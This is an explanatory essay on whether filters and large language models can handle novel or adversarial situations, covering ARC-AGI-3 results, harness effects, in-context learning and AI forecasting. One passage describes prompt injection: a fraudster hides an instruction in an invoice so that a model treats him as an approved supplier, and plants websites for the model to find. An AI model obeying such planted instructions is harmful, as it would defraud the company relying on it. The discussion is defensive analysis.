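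*Rate limits* restrict how often someone can try. Against the earlier filter that stops 99.9% of independent attempts, an attacker has a 1% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts, compared with 63% in 1,000. Limits also slow an attacker who has already succeeded. If a new account may send only 100 messages an hour and the provider needs three days to react, a working spam message reaches at most 7,200 people from that account instead of a million. But this protection assumes that accounts are hard to get, because a spammer with 100 accounts can make 10 attempts from each, or 1,000 in total. A limit of 20 submissions per app would not have hindered the attacker in McFadden and colleagues' study at all.

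*Recovery* means repairing the damage from attacks that succeed, as some will. A company that keeps daily copies of its files can restore them after an attacker encrypts or deletes the originals, whatever method the attacker used. For this to work, the copies must be out of the attacker's reach, at least one must date from before the break-in, and someone must have tested restoring files from them. But a backup can't make stolen passwords secret again or return money that has left the country.

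These protections go out of date too. Employees change jobs and keep their old access, and allow-lists fill up with programs that nobody uses any more. But the protections usually need updating when the company changes something, not whenever an attacker has a new idea, so the company has a better chance of keeping up.

Combining several of these protections helps most when they fail for different reasons. Multiplying their failure rates without checking for a common weakness would be a mistake, as with the five spam detectors that shared a blind spot. In many companies that weakness is the administrator's account. If one password controls the access rights, the allow-list, the isolated computers and the backups, an attacker who steals it can switch off all four.

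## Do larger and more general models escape the limit?

The filters and detectors described so far each learned one task from one kind of data. Developers train a *large language model* on an enormous range of text and then on many kinds of tasks, so a single model can sort mail, write programs and search the web. But all of its training data still comes from the past.

### Why sceptics expect the same failures

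When two possible futures fit the past data equally well, the data can't show which one is coming, whether it contains 40,000 messages or a trillion words. Broader data leaves fewer gaps for an opponent to exploit, but he needs only one and can keep looking until he finds it.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In *The last few months have been devastating*, which covers 2025, he writes that newer models that reason step by step before answering "still can't solve distribution shift". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, also says that language models can't extrapolate outside their training distribution, but he adds that this distribution is so big that they can do things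 that seem very creative.

Melanie Mitchell and a colleague tested the claim with letter puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" They then asked similar questions using an alphabet in a different order, for example with "b" and "u" swapped. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that people still did well, while every GPT model they tried did worse. Those models are now old, but the design is good because it changes only the familiar order of the alphabet and keeps the type of puzzle the same.

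### Learning the new situation instead of predicting it

The first part of the reply to the sceptics is that fewer cases are wholly new to a broadly trained model. The spam filter had no basis for linking a QR code to a parking permit rather than to fraud, because no message in its training data had contained a QR code. A language model's training data describes both uses, so the model can estimate which is more likely in a given message.

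This makes the sceptical claim harder to test. Someone replying to Howard in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asks what would still count as outside the training distribution if that distribution includes everything anyone has written and every recombination of it. After any failure, people can say the case must have been outside the distribution, so for a fair test they have to decide in advance which cases are new.

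The other part of the reply is that a model doesn't have to foresee a situation if it can learn about it on arrival. A provider can give a language model 20 messages with QR codes, each labelled as fraud or legitimate, and ask about the next one. The model often picks up the pattern, although nobody has retrained it. This is *in-context learning*, where the context is all the text the model has in front of it, including examples, search results and the record of its own earlier actions. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a system as

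$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t).$$

The system chooses an action $a_t$ based on its current observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$. Its weights $\theta$ stay fixed and only the context changes, so the system can adapt within seconds.

An in-context learner can cope with a change in the relation between messages and labels, which an ordinary filter cannot, but it still needs the relation between evidence and conclusions to stay the same. In the example, it relies on the rule that a message resembling 20 known frauds is probably fraud too. That kind of rule held across many tasks during training, so it is much more likely to last than any particular fact about spam. It can still fail, for instance if the fraudster supplied some of the 20 labels. And the first QR code is as hard to classify as before until the learner has some labels or something else to look up.

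### When the rules change midway

More context helps only while the older part of it still applies. Suppose a user has kept 40 newsletters from a shop and then starts to report them as spam. Each choice matches the user's real wishes 95% of the time. A learner that assumes these wishes never change needs 41 reports to classify the newsletters as unwanted. A learner that allows a 1% chance of a change before each message puts the probability that they are unwanted at 17% after one report, 80% after two and 99% after three.

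The second learner adapts much faster, but it is also easier to fool, like a filter trained on a short window of recent mail. Someone who inserts three false reports into its context can change its conclusion, whereas the first learner's conclusion would stay the same after 40. No setting gives both quick adaptation and resistance to false evidence, unless the learner has some other way to tell which reports are genuine.

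What a learner should discard also depends on what has changed. If a machine's buttons swap functions, the old record of what each one did is wrong, but the goal is still right. That record remains right if only the goal changes, though the old rewards become misleading. Run and Ding add that outdated context, such as old malware samples, can become useful again.

They argue that systems in changing environments typically fail by trusting outdated or contradictory context too much. They also point out that many evaluations measure only how well a system handles new tasks, or how much it improves with longer context. Neither measurement shows whether the system recovers after a change, so good results on new tasks are little evidence that it can handle tasks whose rules change halfway.

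### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how well systems handle new tasks is ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

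The designers tried to keep memory from helping. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols and are meant to differ from existing video games. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published only 25 games and gave the other 110 a wider range of mechanics, so practising on the public games is of limited help.

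The score measures how quickly a system learns. If people typically need $h$ actions to complete a level and the system needs $a$, it earns about

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system therefore earns 25% if it takes twice as many actions as people do. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first one by luck. A total score of 62.7% could mean that a system completed every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it matched them on some games and failed the rest.

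In March 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't handle anything unfamiliar.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games, but with a different *harness*, the software that passes each picture to the model and its actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model must write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of dropping parts of it. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% reflects better models, but the further rise to 99.9% reflects better memory for the same model, so comparing 0.50% with 99.9% would mix the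 two. ARC Prize's *Results* shows several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97% by November 2026. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so these scores probably also come from the Provider Adapter harness.

The effect of the harness is evidence about in-context learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost its private reasoning after every action and, in long games, also lost the oldest part of the record. When OpenAI let it keep both, in condensed form where necessary, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Although OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and the public games are the easier ones, the weights were the same in both runs, so the gain must have come from what the model could learn and retain during play.

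A sceptic can reply that the games have become familiar to the models. Anyone can generate thousands of similar games, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used still puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the codes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible factor in a later jump to 30% on the games in July, which Anthropic hadn't explained. Success on one test also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first set of still puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the games.

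So outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from a general ability to learn and how much from practice on similar games. Either would help a company whose problems resemble the games. Practice helps less with fraud, because nobody can generate next year's tricks and check them automatically.

The games also don't pose the problem of outdated context. Their rules are deterministic, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones, so a system could do very well without ever discarding a rule it had found to be true.

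### Facts that expire

A language model's weights contain many facts that go out of date, such as who runs a company or which version of a program is current. A web search can add the new fact to the context, but the model then has to use the new text over what it learned in training. Suppose it learned a supplier's bank details and then finds a page, dated yesterday, that gives a new account number. The page could be a genuine update or a fraud, and the text may be the same in both cases. Always relying on the newer source would keep the model up to date but make it easy to defraud, while always relying on training would lead it to send payments to old accounts.

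A model can sometimes handle a situation that its training data didn't cover, at least when the situation resembles one that the data did cover. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is only weak evidence, because it is a single success and the game is a sequel.

### Forecasting real events

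Forecasting provides broader evidence, because the answers don't exist when the questions are asked. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecast of 50% on every question. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions where lower scores are better, leading models later scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecasts. The general public scored about 0.121, and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.096.

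Later systems look up information before they predict. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model searches the news, a supervisor model reconciles differing forecasts for the same event, and a statistical step corrects known biases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

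The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment runs a superforecasting business, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute admits that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Live contests avoid this problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were ahead of the bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, although one of the four leads could have been chance. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

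Models can predict events after their training at least about as well as very good human forecasters, but a good average over many questions may hide failures when a trend breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models can do worse in such cases. They simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure made them fall. They gave each model the numbers from the rising part, without context, and asked for a range of likely values for later dates. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was $-0.62$. It was $+0.61$ when the numbers had grown linearly before a similar break.

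Suppose, for example, that weekly cases start at 100 and double every week. A model that projects the doubling forward predicts 102,400 cases after ten weeks, while a cruder model that adds 100 each week predicts 1,100. If the authorities step in and cases fall to 500 by then, the first model is off by about 100,000 and the second by 600. In the experiments, mainly the top of the predicted range rose too far.

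Merrill and colleagues found the same in real data. In 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead but worse at twenty. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. For COVID-19 it made the correlation between capability and accuracy positive, but for hyperinflation it made no difference, even though the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still gave too much weight to the existing trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

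Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure, because a forecast can lose at most one point on each, however far off the expected number is. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts that way, more capable models looked better again. The results on ForecastBench therefore don't show that the problem is gone, though models released since the study may handle it better. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add questions that forecasters answer with a range.

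It is also less clear how well AI systems can forecast the effects of an action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before it was published, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A government choosing a policy or a provider choosing a filter needs this kind of forecast, because its choice will change how people behave.

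### Why an opponent is harder than a new game

Nobody changes the games in ARC-AGI-3 to defeat a particular player. The player sees the result of every move, and a wrong move loses only part of the score. A company that pays a forged invoice, however, may find out weeks later and can't undo the payment. Once its system has learned to spot one kind of forgery, fraudsters switch to another.

An opponent can also tamper with the evidence. If a model investigates an invoice by searching the web, the fraudster can build the website it finds. He can also hide an instruction in the invoice to treat him as an approved supplier. Any information the model can use to adapt can also mislead it. Published safeguards for language models have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them.

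Prediction markets are a little closer to an adversarial test, because other traders profit from a forecaster's mistakes. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting firm, had gained 6% since June on an initial \$100,000. But traders usually can't control the event or forge news about it, and a few months of profit may be luck.

General models also help the attacker. Suppose a fraudster has \$1,000 and each new draft costs him \$1. He can make 1,000 attempts, which gives him a 63% chance of getting at least one past the earlier filter that stops 99.9% of them. If a language model writes drafts for one cent each, he can afford 100,000, and the filter would have to stop 99.999% of them to keep his chance at 63%. If the filter uses a public model, he can also test drafts on his own copy before sending any.

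The provider can use the same kind of model to read each message closely, look up the sender and compare an invoice with earlier ones. It can also have the model attack its own filter before release, and every gap it closes this way is closed to all attackers. But the provider has to check harmless mail too. At one cent per message, checking ten million messages a day costs \$100,000. It would probably reserve the careful checks for doubtful messages, which gives the fraudster a reason to make messages look ordinary. Which side gains more from better models therefore depends on what each attempt and each check costs, and on whether the provider finds a weakness before the attacker does, since repairs are much slower than attacks.

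### How people compare

The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 makes people seem a more reliable standard than they are. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, the figure means that at least two people completed each game. People completed 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The designers revised or dropped games that people found too difficult, so the test covers only the kinds of novelty that some people can handle. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

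Deception also works on people. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. American shares lost \$136 billion in value, by CSET's figure, and recovered within minutes. CSET partly blames algorithms that rated the message as reliable, which led many people to trade on it. Apparently, both the programs and the people who traded missed that no other reliable source had reported any explosions.

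A group of people has one advantage over many copies of the same model because its members have had different experiences. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, who can then warn the others. If a company replaces 100 clerks with 100 copies of one model, the copies have the same blind spots.
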